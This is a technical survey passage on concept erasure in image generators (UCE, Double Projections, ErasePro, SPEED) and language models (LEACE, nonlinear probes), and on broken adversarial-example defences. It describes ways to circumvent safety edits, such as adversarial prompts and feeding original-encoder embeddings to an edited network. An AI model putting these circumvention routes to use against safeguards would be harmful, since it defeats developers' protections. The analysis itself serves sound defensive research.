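Kumar and colleagues applied UCE and LocoEdit to Stable Diffusion 3.5, Flux and two sizes of Infinity, a model that builds images by predicting tokens. They used ordinary prompts that named the concept, and a vision-language model classified the images. Their tables give the percentage of images in which the concept was absent. Subtracting this from 100 gives the percentage in which the classifier still recognised the concept, which can be compared with the percentage for the unedited models.

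| Model | Objects: unedited | Objects: UCE | Objects: LocoEdit | Styles: unedited | Styles: UCE | Styles: LocoEdit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 94.3 | 15.6 | 62.1 | 62.1 | 38.2 | 58.5 |
| Flux | 95.3 | 12.6 | 64.3 | 31.8 | 32.6 | 33.6 |
| Infinity-2B | 95.6 | 27.5 | 14.3 | 38.8 | 31.4 | 18.7 |
| Infinity-8B | 96.4 | 24.7 | 11.3 | 63.2 | 23.3 | 19.9 |

UCE removes most objects from all four models, but it leaves many more than the 2.6% that Gandikota and colleagues reported for the original Stable Diffusion. On Flux, Kumar and colleagues report that UCE removed 67.43% of styles, but the classifier also failed to recognise the style in 68.2% of the unedited model's images, so by this measure neither edit removed any styles.

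Success rates for adversarial prompts should also be compared with those on the unedited model. Prompts from Ring-A-Bell, which needs no access to the edited model, succeeded 58.08% of the time on unedited Stable Diffusion 3.5 and 43.44% after UCE. On Flux, the rates were 28.43% and 24.45%. The lower rate on Flux is mostly due to the unedited model or to the attack, originally designed for Stable Diffusion 1.4. UCE had a larger effect on Infinity-8B, where the rate fell from 56.34% to 24.43%. Performance dropped sharply when Kumar and colleagues used either closed-form method to remove up to ten concepts one after another.

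Everyone who ran these 2026 comparisons was proposing a rival method, so they had little reason to tune the UCE baseline carefully. Their exact figures for UCE may therefore be less reliable, especially where they differ as much as the golf-ball results do.

Farashah, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *TEA*, attach a theorem to typed prompts rather than to listed vectors. They fine-tune the text encoder and leave the image network unchanged, so theirs is not a closed-form edit. Let $R_c$ be the probability that a random prompt requesting the concept produces it, and $R_0$ the same probability for prompts that don't request it. They prove that

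$$R_c \le R_0 + \tfrac{1}{2}d,$$

where $\tfrac{1}{2}d$ is the largest difference, over a specified class of classifiers, in how often a classifier flags the two kinds of prompt from their embeddings. If $R_0$ is 1% and no classifier in the class achieves a difference above 10 percentage points, requests for a golf ball produce one at most 11% of the time.

This bound covers the finished image, which no equation about keys and values does, but it is hard to calculate. The class has to include classifiers that account for how likely the image network is to draw a golf ball from any given embedding, but Farashah and colleagues train only a single discriminator to tell the embeddings apart. A better discriminator might succeed where theirs fails, so its failure puts no upper limit on $d$. The bound is also only an average over a distribution of prompts, so it is weak against an attacker who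 chooses the prompt.

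## Double Projections: an exact theorem and an inexact model

Zhang and colleagues offer a guarantee that takes a few seconds to compute and holds exactly, though it covers single matrices rather than finished images, as TEA's bound does. They object that UCE's least-squares fit can miss both the anchor's output and the outputs it should preserve. Their method, Double Projections, requires the edit to preserve those outputs, then uses the remaining freedom to match the anchor's output exactly.

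### The two projections

The first projection chooses the anchor. The developer lists some harmless concepts, and their embeddings (the columns of a matrix $S$) span a "safe subspace". The anchor is the point of this subspace closest to the erased embedding $c$:

$$a = S(S^\top S)^+S^\top c.$$

The raised plus sign marks the pseudoinverse, which exists even if the safe embeddings are linearly dependent. The anchor is usually a blend of safe embeddings that matches no particular word. Adding concepts to the safe subspace tends to bring the anchor closer to $c$, so the weights need to change less. If the subspace grows to include $c$, the anchor is $c$ itself and there is no edit.

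Most of the published results don't use this projection. For the object tests, Zhang and colleagues used one anchor word per object, suggested by ChatGPT, such as "sphere" for golf ball and "cucumber" for tench. They tried a larger safe subspace when erasing churches from Flux, and the classifier still recognised a church in 3% of images with "tower" and "factory" as anchors, compared with 12% with "factory" alone.

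The second projection confines the weight change to the null space of the preserved embeddings. Let $n$ be the part of $c$ that is orthogonal to all of them. The edit is

$$\Delta = W_0(a-c)\,\frac{n^\top}{\|n\|^2}.$$

For a preserved embedding $p$, $n^\top p = 0$, so $\Delta p = 0$. For the erased one, $n^\top c = \|n\|^2$, so the new matrix maps $c$ exactly to $W_0a$. (If $c$ lies in the preserved span, $n$ is zero and no such edit exists.)

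Theorem 4.1 states that if $\Delta$ is zero on every preserved embedding, then $Wv = W_0v$ for every vector $v$ in their span. This follows directly from linearity. When the preserved list is long, the developer can keep only its strongest directions. For that case, Zhang and colleagues prove that no preserved output moves by more than the size of the update times the largest discarded singular value.

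### The edit's effect on every input

Theorem 4.1 covers only the preserved span, but the formula determines what happens to all other vectors too. As with UCE, $W_0$ is a common factor, so $W = W_0M$ with

$$M = I - (c-a)\,\frac{n^\top}{\|n\|^2}.$$

Every edited layer has the same $M$, because the anchor and the preserved list are the same throughout.

Now suppose that the anchor lies in the preserved span, so that $n^\top a = 0$. For any vector $v$,

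$$n^\top Mv = n^\top v - \frac{n^\top c - n^\top a}{\|n\|^2}\,n^\top v = 0.$$

So $M$ removes the component along $n$ from every input, including unlisted inputs, and leaves vectors without that component unchanged. Applying $M$ twice therefore has the same effect as applying it once, which makes it a projection. It is generally oblique, because it moves vectors along $c - a$ rather than along $n$.

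Take three dimensions, with preserved embedding $(0, 1, 0)$, erased embedding $(0.6, 0.8, 0)$ and anchor $(0, 0.8, 0)$. The part of the erased embedding orthogonal to the preserved one is $n = (0.6, 0, 0)$, and

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

$M$ always removes the first coordinate. Here the projection is orthogonal because the anchor is the closest point to $c$ in the preserved span. If the anchor were $(0, 1, 0)$, $M$ would still remove the first coordinate, but it would also add one third of its value to the second coordinate.

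Double Projections can therefore prevent the exact recovery that UCE normally allows. The erased embedding $c$ has a component along $n$ and no output of $M$ does, so no vector $y$ satisfies $My = c$. If the original key and value matrices don't all map the same nonzero vector to zero, the derived embedding does not exist, and no vector entered directly into the edited layers can restore the exact original response to $c$.

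### When the anchor is not on the list

Theorem 4.1 places no condition on the anchor. If the anchor has a component along $n$, then $M$ is invertible and the derived embedding exists:

$$M^{-1}c = c + \frac{\|n\|^2}{n^\top a}\,(c-a).$$

Double Projections produces the matrix $B$ from the first golf-ball example when "golf ball" is $(1, 0)$, the preserved "tennis ball" is $(1, 0.1)$ and the anchor is $(0, 1)$. Then $n^\top a/\|n\|^2 = -10$, so the derived embedding is $(1, 0) - 0.1 \times (1, -1) = (0.9, 0.1)$, the unlisted vector that brought back the golf ball.

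A developer can prevent this by adding the anchor to the preserved list, which uses up at most one more direction. Losing one direction matters little in 768 dimensions, but this fix is impossible in the two-dimensional example, where the tennis ball and the anchor already span the whole plane.

### A direction and a concept

With the anchor on the list, the guarantee about the direction $n$ holds for every possible embedding, but it does not ensure that the model can no longer draw a golf ball. Suppose the original model also draws a golf ball from $(0, 0, 1)$, the embedding of a description that avoids the name. The edit leaves this vector unchanged, so the model still draws the ball. The edit also removes the first coordinate of a harmless word at $(0.5, 0, 0.9)$, because the word lies outside the preserved span.

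The direction also depends on what the developer wants to keep. If the erased embedding stayed the same but the preserved embedding were $(1, 0, 0)$ instead of $(0, 1, 0)$, then $n$ would be $(0, 0.8, 0)$ and the edit would remove the second coordinate.

The outputs of $M$ are exactly the vectors orthogonal to $n$. So if the edit covers every route by which text enters the network, and the empty prompt is on the preserved list, the edited model can draw a golf ball from some set of embeddings if and only if the original can draw one from embeddings orthogonal to $n$. Those embeddings span 767 of the 768 dimensions. The original may well be able to draw golf balls from them, since Pham and colleagues' results suggest that several quite different inputs can produce the same concept. A direct test would be to search those 767 dimensions for embeddings that make the original model draw a golf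 ball.

Erasing several embeddings can remove one direction for each, provided that the anchors lie in the preserved span and the parts of the erased embeddings outside that span are linearly independent. A developer could therefore broaden the edit by listing many descriptions of a golf ball, but the proof would still cover only the directions those descriptions supply.

### Results on ordinary prompts

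Zhang and colleagues compared Double Projections with UCE on ten objects and five artistic styles. In the table, the erased rate is the percentage of images in which a classifier still recognised the erased concept. The preservation drop is the loss of accuracy on the other concepts, in percentage points.

| Test | Erased rate, UCE | Erased rate, Double Projections | Preservation drop, UCE | Preservation drop, Double Projections |
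|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects, Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 7.8 | 0.8 | 6.7 | 2.4 |
| Objects, Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 10.5 | 0.7 | 5.1 | 1.8 |
| Objects, Flux | 23.9 | 1.0 | 2.2 | 0.6 |
| Styles, Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 14.5 | 11.7 | 1.1 | 0.5 |

Double Projections does better in every row and takes 7.4 seconds, compared with 7.2 for UCE. Styles were harder to remove than objects, and the classifier still recognised Picasso's style in 26% of images after the edit.

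Two objects account for most of the difference in erasure between UCE and Double Projections on Stable Diffusion 1.4. After the UCE edit, the classifier still recognised golf balls in 56% of images and cassette players in 12%. Without those two objects, the average recognition rate for erased objects is 1.25% for UCE and 0.75% for Double Projections, a difference of only 0.5 points. The advantage of Double Projections in preservation is more robust, falling from 5.0 points to 1.9 when the same two objects are excluded.

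Zhang and colleagues trace UCE's failures to its released code, which edits only the last token of a phrase. Redirecting "ball" to "sphere" turns the prompt into something like "golf sphere", and the model still draws a golf ball. This can't be the whole explanation, since Gandikota and colleagues also aligned last tokens and got the rate for golf balls down to 0.8%. The choice of anchor probably also matters. When Zhang and colleagues edited all the tokens, UCE's erased rate fell from 12.0% to 2.0% and its preservation drop from 20.8 to 16.2 points. (Their appendix attributes the 12.0% to golf balls, but in the main results it is the figure for cassette players.) Double Projections' preservation drop for cassette players was 3.3 points, so it keeps its advantage there even when UCE edits every token.

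All of these tests use ordinary prompts and involve no search for an adversarial prompt or embedding, so they don't test the algebra's most interesting consequence, the missing derived embedding.

### Why preserved images still change

If the theorem applied to the vectors in a test prompt, a preserved object would look the same before and after the edit, given the same starting noise. The images do change, and Zhang and colleagues give two reasons. The text encoder adds a positional embedding to each token, so "church" as the third word starts from a different vector than "church" as the sixth. The encoder's self-attention then mixes in information from the neighbouring words.

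So the developer may list $(0, 1, 0)$ for "church" when the word's vector in an actual sentence is $(0.1, 1, 0.2)$. The edit in the three-dimensional example changes the latter vector by 0.1, to $(0, 1, 0.2)$, without violating Theorem 4.1.

On Flux, Zhang and colleagues edited the embedding layer instead, where the token vectors don't yet depend on position or neighbours. The same theorem is much more useful there because it covers every sentence built from the preserved words. If every token in a prompt lies in the preserved span, the encoder receives the same input as before the edit, so the image must be the same.

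Even so, the Flux images of non-target concepts changed. Their average LPIPS difference was 0.058, about half of UCE's 0.118; identical images would score zero. Presumably the test prompts contained tokens outside the preserved span, or the edit used a shortened version of the list.

After erasing cassette players from Flux, Zhang and colleagues tested seven more classes, including elephants and mountain bikes. Average accuracy fell by 0.43 points with Double Projections and 4.43 with UCE. They present this as a test of classes outside the preserved set, but in their appendix they describe loudspeakers, one of the seven, as part of that set, so it is unclear how many of the seven were outside it.

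### Exact erasure without a preserved list

ErasePro also satisfies the erasure equation exactly, but it has no preserved list. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-Residual Concept Erasure via Progressive Alignment in Text-to-Image Model*, look for the smallest weight change that maps every listed concept to its anchor's output. For one concept, the answer is

$$\Delta = W_0(a-c)\,\frac{c^\top}{\|c\|^2}.$$

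This is the Double Projections formula with $c$ in place of $n$, and it shifts every vector that overlaps with $c$. In the three-dimensional example, it sends the embedding $(0, 1, 0)$, which Double Projections preserves, to $(-0.48, 1, 0)$.

Chen and colleagues argue that the residual in UCE causes failures on complex prompts because the features of those prompts differ from the ones used in the edit. That difference is also a problem for ErasePro, since its equation is exact only for the listed features. Chen and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that ErasePro's residual is zero only in the equation, not for the whole module, because part of the signal bypasses the edited matrix.

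In their tests on six objects, an automatic classifier still recognised the erased object in 14.8% of UCE's images and in none of ErasePro's. For four artistic styles, the rate was zero for both methods. ErasePro also edits more of the model than UCE does. It starts in the early layers of the text encoder and works towards cross-attention, recomputing the features after each edit, so these figures don't isolate the effect of the exact equation.

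When Chen and colleagues ran the I2P prompts, a detector found 1,234 exposed body parts in the original model's images, 372 after UCE, and 224 or 180 after two versions of ErasePro. A zero residual on the list evidently didn't prevent failures on prompts outside it.

The layer-by-layer edit creates a weakness that an attacker who can supply embeddings could exploit. The edited text encoder already moves the erased concept's features close to the anchor's, so the cross-attention matrices in the image network need little change. A typed prompt passes through all the edited layers, but an attacker who runs the original text encoder separately and feeds its output into the edited image network should bypass much of the edit.

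### How much a preserved list can cover

SPEED imposes the same null-space condition as Double Projections, but Li and colleagues also penalise the size of the weight change. Without the extra constraints described below, the edit for one erased concept becomes

$$\Delta = W_0(a-c)\,\frac{n^\top}{1+\|n\|^2}.$$

The added 1 means that the edit falls short of the anchor. The three methods compare as follows in the three-dimensional example, treating ErasePro as an edit to a single layer:

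| Edit | Erased $(0.6, 0.8, 0)$ becomes | Preserved $(0, 1, 0)$ becomes | Derived embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double Projections | $(0, 0.8, 0)$ | $(0, 1, 0)$ | None |
| ErasePro | $(0, 0.8, 0)$ | $(-0.48, 1, 0)$ | $(1.54, 0.8, 0)$ |
| SPEED | $(0.44, 0.8, 0)$ | $(0, 1, 0)$ | $(0.82, 0.8, 0)$ |

SPEED looks weak here only because the vectors are short. If they were ten times as long, SPEED would leave less than 3% of the first coordinate. The derived embedding would still exist, but much farther away.

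The larger difficulty is that the list can be far longer than the 768 independent directions available. Li and colleagues started with 1,352 fictional characters for one set of tests and 1,734 artists for another. They treated singular values below 0.1 as zero in these tests, so preservation was approximate. SPEED also shortens the list by first computing an edit with no preservation, then keeping only the concepts whose outputs change by more than the average. It adds slightly altered copies of those concepts and requires the outputs for the empty prompt and for the token that starts every prompt to stay exactly the same.

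When Li and colleagues erased Van Gogh's style with a plain null-space edit, the average FID between the original and edited models' images in four other styles was 50.43. With the refinements, it was 29.35. Both edits use the same kind of theorem, so its practical value depends heavily on which vectors the developer puts on the list.

The null space protects the preserved concepts but does little to make erasure robust. In tests of nudity erasure, the UnlearnDiff attack succeeded 75% of the time against SPEED and 80% against UCE. After Li and colleagues added RECE-style adversarial editing to SPEED, the rate fell to 45%.

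*Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference*, published in October 2026, notes that SPEED's null-space guarantee "covers only the span of the finite retain set". It studies edits made one after another, where small changes to prompts outside that set accumulate. If 100 edits each move an output by 0.01, the total movement is 1 when they all push in the same direction and 0.1 when they are all at right angles to one another.

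*Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* reports an FID of 107.2 on 1,000 unrelated captions after SPEED erased 100 celebrities one at a time. Li and colleagues reported 44.97 in a similar test that erased 100 celebrities at once. The newer paper's method, CEASE, adds the shared anchor to the vectors that each edit must preserve. When it detects interference, it also steers the new update away from the main output directions of earlier updates. CEASE reduced FID to 46.2, but a vision-language model recognised 3.5% of the erased celebrities, up from 0.3%.

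The paper also measured how far the edits moved the matrices' outputs. For unrelated captions, UCE's final shift was slightly smaller than CEASE's, but its images were far worse. Even for captions outside the preserved list, then, a small change at one layer does not reliably predict the effect on the image.

### Replacing a word in every prompt

*TRACE* (Carter, 2025) claims a guarantee about images rather than layer outputs. Its theorem concerns a word $w$ and a neutral word $u$, with embeddings $e_w$ and $e_u$, and assumes that every edited key and value matrix gives the same output for both embeddings. It concludes that for any prompt containing $w$, the edited model produces the same distribution of images as the original model would if $u$ replaced $w$.

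The conclusion doesn't follow. If every key and value matrix is zero, all words have the same output, so the assumption holds. But the edited model's output no longer depends on the prompt, while the original model's output still depends on the rest of the sentence. The proof also needs the edited output for $u$ to equal the original output for $u$, and the outputs for all other tokens to stay the same.

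Carter's own formula fails the first of these. It removes the direction $d = e_w - e_u$ from the input:

$$\Delta = -\frac{W_0\,dd^\top}{\|d\|^2}.$$

If $W_0$ is the identity matrix, $e_w = (1, 0)$ and $e_u = (0, 1)$, the edited matrix sends both to $(0.5, 0.5)$, which is not the original output for either word. Double Projections avoids this problem when the anchor is on the preserved list.

The text encoder causes another problem, because replacing "ball" with "object" also changes the embeddings of the surrounding words. Matching the outputs for those two words alone therefore doesn't make the prompts equivalent. Carter's introduction mentions earlier findings that information about a concept can be hidden in the embeddings of other tokens.

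A theorem of this kind does hold for a simpler edit. Before the encoder adds position information or combines information across tokens, it looks up each token's vector in a table. If a developer overwrites one token's entry with another's, any prompt containing the first token gives the encoder exactly the same input as that prompt with the second token substituted, so both prompts produce the same distribution of images. Prompts without the first token are unaffected. If the developer makes this edit in every text encoder the model uses, the guarantee covers every typed prompt. But the edit amounts to find-and-replace on one token, so it doesn't catch a misspelling that the encoder splits into different tokens, or a description that avoids the concept's name.

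## LEACE: perfect erasure against linear predictors

*LEACE: Perfect linear concept erasure in closed form* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph et al., 2023) introduced least-squares concept erasure, or LEACE. The method starts from a large sample of a model's activations, each with a label such as "noun" or "verb", and needs no list of words or prompts. Unlike in the work on image models, erasure here is meant to make the label unpredictable from the activation, and whether the model can still produce nouns is a separate question.

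### Linear guardedness

A linear predictor turns an activation $x$ into a score for each class, $Ax + b$, and a loss function measures how badly the scores fit the true label. The activations linearly guard the label if, for every convex loss, no linear predictor achieves a lower average loss than the best constant guess. Convex losses include squared error and the cross-entropy loss of logistic regression.

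Belrose and colleagues prove that activations linearly guard a label exactly when every component of the activation has zero covariance with the label, or equivalently, when all classes have the same mean activation. Under a convex loss, a predictor's average loss over a class is at least the loss at its average score for that class. For a linear predictor, that average score is the score at the class mean. If all classes share the same mean, a linear predictor therefore can't do better than a constant guess that gives every input the score at that mean. If the means differ, logistic regression can use the difference to beat the constant guess.

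### The map and its factors

Let $\mu$ be the mean of the activations and $\Sigma$ their covariance matrix. LEACE replaces each activation with

$$r(x) = x - E(x-\mu), \qquad E = \Sigma^{1/2}\,\Pi\,\Sigma^{-1/2}.$$

The rightmost factor of $E$, $\Sigma^{-1/2}$, rescales the centred activation so that every direction has the same variance. The projection $\Pi$ keeps only the directions that covary with the label after this rescaling, and $\Sigma^{1/2}$ undoes the rescaling. LEACE subtracts the result from $x$. Of all affine maps that bring the covariance with the label to zero, this one changes $x$ the least in mean square.

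For a label with two values, let $s$ be the covariance of the activation with the label. Then

$$E = s\,\frac{s^\top\Sigma^{-1}}{s^\top\Sigma^{-1}s}.$$

This is ROME's exact-hit formula with the identity as the matrix to edit, $s$ as the vector to change, zero as its target, and $\Sigma$ in place of $M$.

Suppose the overall mean is zero, the class means differ only in the first coordinate, and $\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$. LEACE then sends $(x_1, x_2)$ to $(x_2, x_2)$, with a mean squared change of 1. Setting the first coordinate to zero would also guard the label, but with a mean squared change of 2. LEACE changes the data less because it replaces the first coordinate with its best linear prediction from the second.

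If the next layer computes $Ax + b$, a developer can build the map into that layer by changing $A$ to $A(I-E)$ and $b$ to $b + AE\mu$. This is an ordinary closed-form weight edit, but the developer has to make it in every layer that reads the activation.

The map removes the same component from every input, much as Double Projections does. But it makes the class means equal only over the distribution that supplied the sample, and equal means stop only linear predictors. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover a specific list of inputs, the worst case in a region, or any single prompt.

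### A concept in the spread

Suppose an activation is a single number. It is $-1$ or $1$ with equal probability in class A, and $-3$ or $3$ with equal probability in class B. Both classes have mean zero, so the activation has zero covariance with the label and LEACE changes nothing. Yet the rule "class B if $|x| > 2$" separates the classes perfectly.

A linear score is still useful here. The rule "class B if $x > 2$" classifies all of class A and half of class B correctly, so if the classes are equally common it is 75% accurate, compared with 50% for a constant guess. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which covers only convex losses, because the number of errors is not a convex loss. Logistic regression minimises a convex loss, so it would produce a constant predictor, and an audit that relied on it would miss the better rule.

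The guarantee also fails if the mix of inputs changes. If somebody sends only positive inputs, the class means become 1 and 3, and a linear predictor can tell the classes apart without error.

### Part of speech in language models

Belrose and colleagues first erased gender from the representations that BERT, an older language model, computes for short biographies. Logistic regression could then guess a person's gender no better than chance, while accuracy at predicting profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. The typical gap between men and women in how often the classifier recognised their profession fell from 0.198 to 0.084. When they retrained the profession classifier on the erased representations, the gap rose to 0.158.

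They then erased part of speech from the input to every block of seven larger language models. Like MEMIT, the procedure starts with the lowest layer and recomputes the activations after each edit. They used about four million tokens for fitting and another four million or so for testing, and tagged the parts of speech automatically. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. The table gives the loss in bits per byte of text (lower is better). The last column is the loss of a predictor that uses only token frequencies.

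| Model | Unedited | Random directions | LEACE | Token frequencies only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 13B | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.84 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.90 | 0.99 | 2.79 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.64 | 0.66 | 3.57 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 2.66 |

After the edit, three of the four Pythia models predicted text worse than token frequencies alone would. These models evidently depend heavily on linearly readable information about part of speech, or on other information that the edit also removes. The experiment doesn't measure whether they can still distinguish nouns from verbs by other means. Belrose and colleagues call for tests that use much narrower concepts and measure behaviour.

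An edit at one layer may not last, because later layers can recompute the concept from what remains. In *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (2026), a linear predictor using the first block's output explained 90.3% of the variance in an object's apparent spatial extent before LEACE and none of it afterward. The study notes that this doesn't establish whether later blocks rebuild the information. The edit also made redshift harder to predict. Its predictability fell by 0.105 right after the edit but by only 0.054 at the end of the encoder, so later blocks seem to have recovered about half of the loss.

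### Choosing the largest of several scores

The output layer of a language model is a log-linear model, which computes linear scores and turns them into probabilities with a softmax. Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022) show in *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* that such a layer can recover a concept that linear predictors can't find, contrary to what researchers had assumed.

The classes at $\pm 1$ and $\pm 3$ show why. Take three outputs with the scores $-x-2$, $0$ and $x-2$. The middle score is the largest at $-1$ and $1$, the first at $-3$ and the last at $3$. Each score is linear, but knowing which is largest always reveals the class. Ravfogel and colleagues prove more generally that if linear boundaries divide the space into regions that each contain only one class, some log-linear model with enough outputs reveals almost all the information about the concept.

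"Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications" also proves that a classifier with only two outputs can't leak the concept if the means are equal and no thresholded linear rule can predict the concept. The 75% rule violates the second condition.

One experiment used RLACE, an iterative method with the same aim as LEACE, to erase gender from BERT's representations of biographies. Linear predictors then did at most 2% better than always guessing the majority gender. The experiment next trained two log-linear models together, one to sort the biographies into a few groups and one to guess gender from the group. Four to eight groups were enough to recover gender almost completely. Because the groups were chosen to reveal gender, this result is a worst case for a downstream classifier. Ordinary classifiers trained to tell two professions apart revealed much less about gender.

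### What nonlinear probes recover

In *MANCE*, Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026) applied LEACE to the middle layers of 13 language models, with 0.5 to 27 billion parameters, to erase the concepts of sycophancy, gender and safety. They then trained a small neural network to predict each concept from the erased activations. On average, the network beat a majority guess by 18.6 percentage points, and it was at chance in only 5 of the 39 cases.

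For sycophancy in Mistral 7B, the network was right 92.0% of the time, compared with 55.1% for a majority guess. Avitan and colleagues then also removed the two directions in which the classes' spread differed most, and accuracy fell to 55.1%. So the leak in this model came from a difference in spread, as in the $\pm 1$ and $\pm 3$ example. For gender, the same step lowered the network's average accuracy over the 13 models only from 74.3% to 68.7%, compared with a majority rate of 53.9%.

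Such probes can miss information that is present. For gender in Gemma 3 12B, the network was at chance after LEACE but reached 60.6% after the additional projection. A projection can't add information, so the information must already have been there when the network was at chance.

Avitan and colleagues' own method then pushes the activations, step by step, towards points where a nonlinear probe fails. It brought probe performance down to chance in most of the 39 cases. But they chose the best step for each case using its score on the test data, which makes the method look better than it is, and they offer no guarantee that other probes would fail too.

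*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) proves a theorem that covers all predictors, not only linear ones. The method trains one network to compress the activation and another to reconstruct it from the compressed version and the concept's label. If the reconstruction is perfect and the compressed version is statistically independent of the concept, then no predictor can recover the concept from the compressed version, which keeps all the other information in the activation. The proof assumes that the concept is independent of that other information. Training also has only finite samples to use, and Simai and colleagues acknowledge that it may not achieve perfect reconstruction or independence.

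Belrose and colleagues conjecture that blocking every nonlinear predictor without destroying other information requires detailed knowledge of how the data arose. In the worst case, an activation could contain the label in encrypted form.

### Predictors that know something else

An attacker may have other information to combine with the erased activation. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies chest X-rays that a hospital shares as embeddings so that others can detect a collapsed lung. The hospital wants to hide whether the patient had a chest tube, which reveals past treatment. Most patients with a tube have a collapsed lung, and most patients without a tube don't.

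This association creates a conflict. Suppose that 80% of patients with a tube have a collapsed lung, compared with 20% of the others, and that an erased activation has these averages:

| | Collapsed lung | No collapsed lung |
|---|---|---|
| Tube | 0.4 | −0.6 |
| No tube | 1 | 0 |

The average is $0.8 \times 0.4 - 0.2 \times 0.6 = 0.2$ with a tube and $0.2 \times 1 + 0.8 \times 0 = 0.2$ without, so the activation linearly guards tube status. But among patients with the same diagnosis, the average is 0.6 lower with a tube. He and colleagues prove that if the concept and the task are associated, and the class means for the task still differ after the edit, the concept must covary with the activation within at least one of the task's classes.

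They measured leakage by AUROC, the chance that a predictor ranks a random patient with a tube above one without, which is 0.5 for guessing. After LEACE, a linear predictor scored exactly 0.5 on the data used to fit the edit. Attackers who knew the diagnosis scored 0.771 on new patients with the same diagnosis, down from 0.870 before the edit. A second version of LEACE, which equalises the means within each diagnosis, barely changed this score (0.767), because the best attackers were often nonlinear. The second version did restore most of the performance lost on the intended use. The AUROC of a linear predictor of collapsed lungs had fallen from 0.907 to 0.731 under LEACE, and the second version raised it to 0.865.

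He and colleagues also erased attributes from photographs of celebrities, using 85 pairs of attributes and four vision models. On people not used to fit the edit, linear attackers scored between 0.538 and 0.554, so the means were only approximately equal for those people. Small neural networks scored between 0.863 and 0.903.

LEACE can severely reduce accuracy on the intended task. In *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations*, Pont and Garth (2026) tested it on Waterbirds, a collection of bird photographs in which the type of bird correlates with the background. The lowest accuracy for any group of images fell from 56.5% to 13.7%.

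### The rest of the model as a predictor

In a generative model, the layers after the edit are themselves a nonlinear predictor. Two units that replace negative numbers with zero can compute $\max(x, 0) + \max(-x, 0) = |x|$, which separates the classes at $\pm 1$ and $\pm 3$. Attention also brings in activations from other positions, which can help the model recover the concept as the diagnosis helped the attacker. He and colleagues give an extreme case, in which the erased activation records only whether two independent coin flips differ. By itself it reveals nothing about either coin, but together with one coin it determines the other. So a later layer can recover the concept even when the erased activation is completely independent of it, which is a much stronger condition than LEACE guarantees.

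Once a layer has computed $|x|$, the class means are 1 and 3, and a second LEACE edit can remove the difference, so it makes sense to edit every layer in turn. But each edit equalises the class means only over the fitting data, and the next layer can still use any information that linear predictors miss.

After an edit, a probe may recover information that the model does not use. The probe is trained to find that information, whereas the model's later layers were trained on unedited activations, and the part-of-speech results suggest that these layers rely heavily on linearly encoded information. An edit may therefore change the model's output on ordinary prompts even when a probe can still recover the concept. But anyone who can fine-tune the model can train its later layers to recover the concept too.

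## Certified defences against adversarial examples

LEACE's guarantee holds on average over a distribution of inputs. Certified defences for image classifiers instead prove, for a single image, that no change below a stated size can alter the classifier's answer. The proof covers the whole network, from pixels to label. Researchers turned to such proofs after attackers defeated many defences supported only by tests.

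### Defences that fell to better searches

To make an adversarial example, an attacker usually computes a gradient, which shows how small changes to the picture would affect the classifier's scores. The attacker then changes the picture slightly to favour a wrong answer, and repeats both steps. The developer of a defence can run the same search and report how often it fails, but that figure depends on how good the search is.

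Defensive distillation was an early defence against adversarial examples. The developer trains one network, then trains a second of the same size to reproduce the first one's output probabilities. During training, both networks divide their class scores by a "temperature", such as 100, before converting them to probabilities. In use, the second network skips the division. In the original tests, the defence cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%. *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2016) reported that it also worked against a second standard attack.

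In the same month, Carlini and Wagner slightly modified a standard attack and obtained the wrong label they wanted for 96.4% of images (*Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, 2016). Their longer paper, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), introduced three new attacks that succeeded every time.

Carlini and Wagner also explained why the earlier attacks had failed. Because training divides the scores by 100, the network learns to make them about 100 times larger. If two classes have scores of 5 and 0, the first has a probability of 0.993, and a small change to the picture still shifts it slightly. If the scores are 500 and 0, the second class has a probability of about $10^{-217}$. A computer using 32-bit numbers rounds both this probability and the gradient to zero, so the search has no direction to follow. But multiplying every score by 100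 doesn't change which one is largest, so the same pictures still fool the classifier. They note that dividing the scores by 100 again repairs one of the earlier attacks but not another, and they could not explain why the second still failed.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine uncertified defences from ICLR 2018, a major machine-learning conference. Seven relied on gradients that misled the attack but left the weakness in place. New attacks completely defeated six of those seven and partly defeated the other, under each defence's own threat model.

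Some of these defences included operations with no useful gradient, such as converting each pixel to a series of on-off steps. Athalye and colleagues replaced these operations with smooth approximations when computing the gradient. Other defences altered the picture at random, so the researchers averaged the gradient over many random draws. Long chains of computation could also make the gradient vanish or explode, and a simpler approximation often solved that problem. The table gives one example of each type of defence, with the classifier's accuracy under attack in per cent. The new attacks could change each pixel by at most 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1.

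| Defence | What misled the search | Accuracy in the developers' tests | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Pixels converted to steps | 50 | 0 |
| Random resizing and padding | A different random change each time | 32.8 | 0 |
| PixelDefend | A long computation to clean up the picture | 46 | 9 |

The developers of random resizing had dismissed an attack over many more random choices as "computationally impossible".

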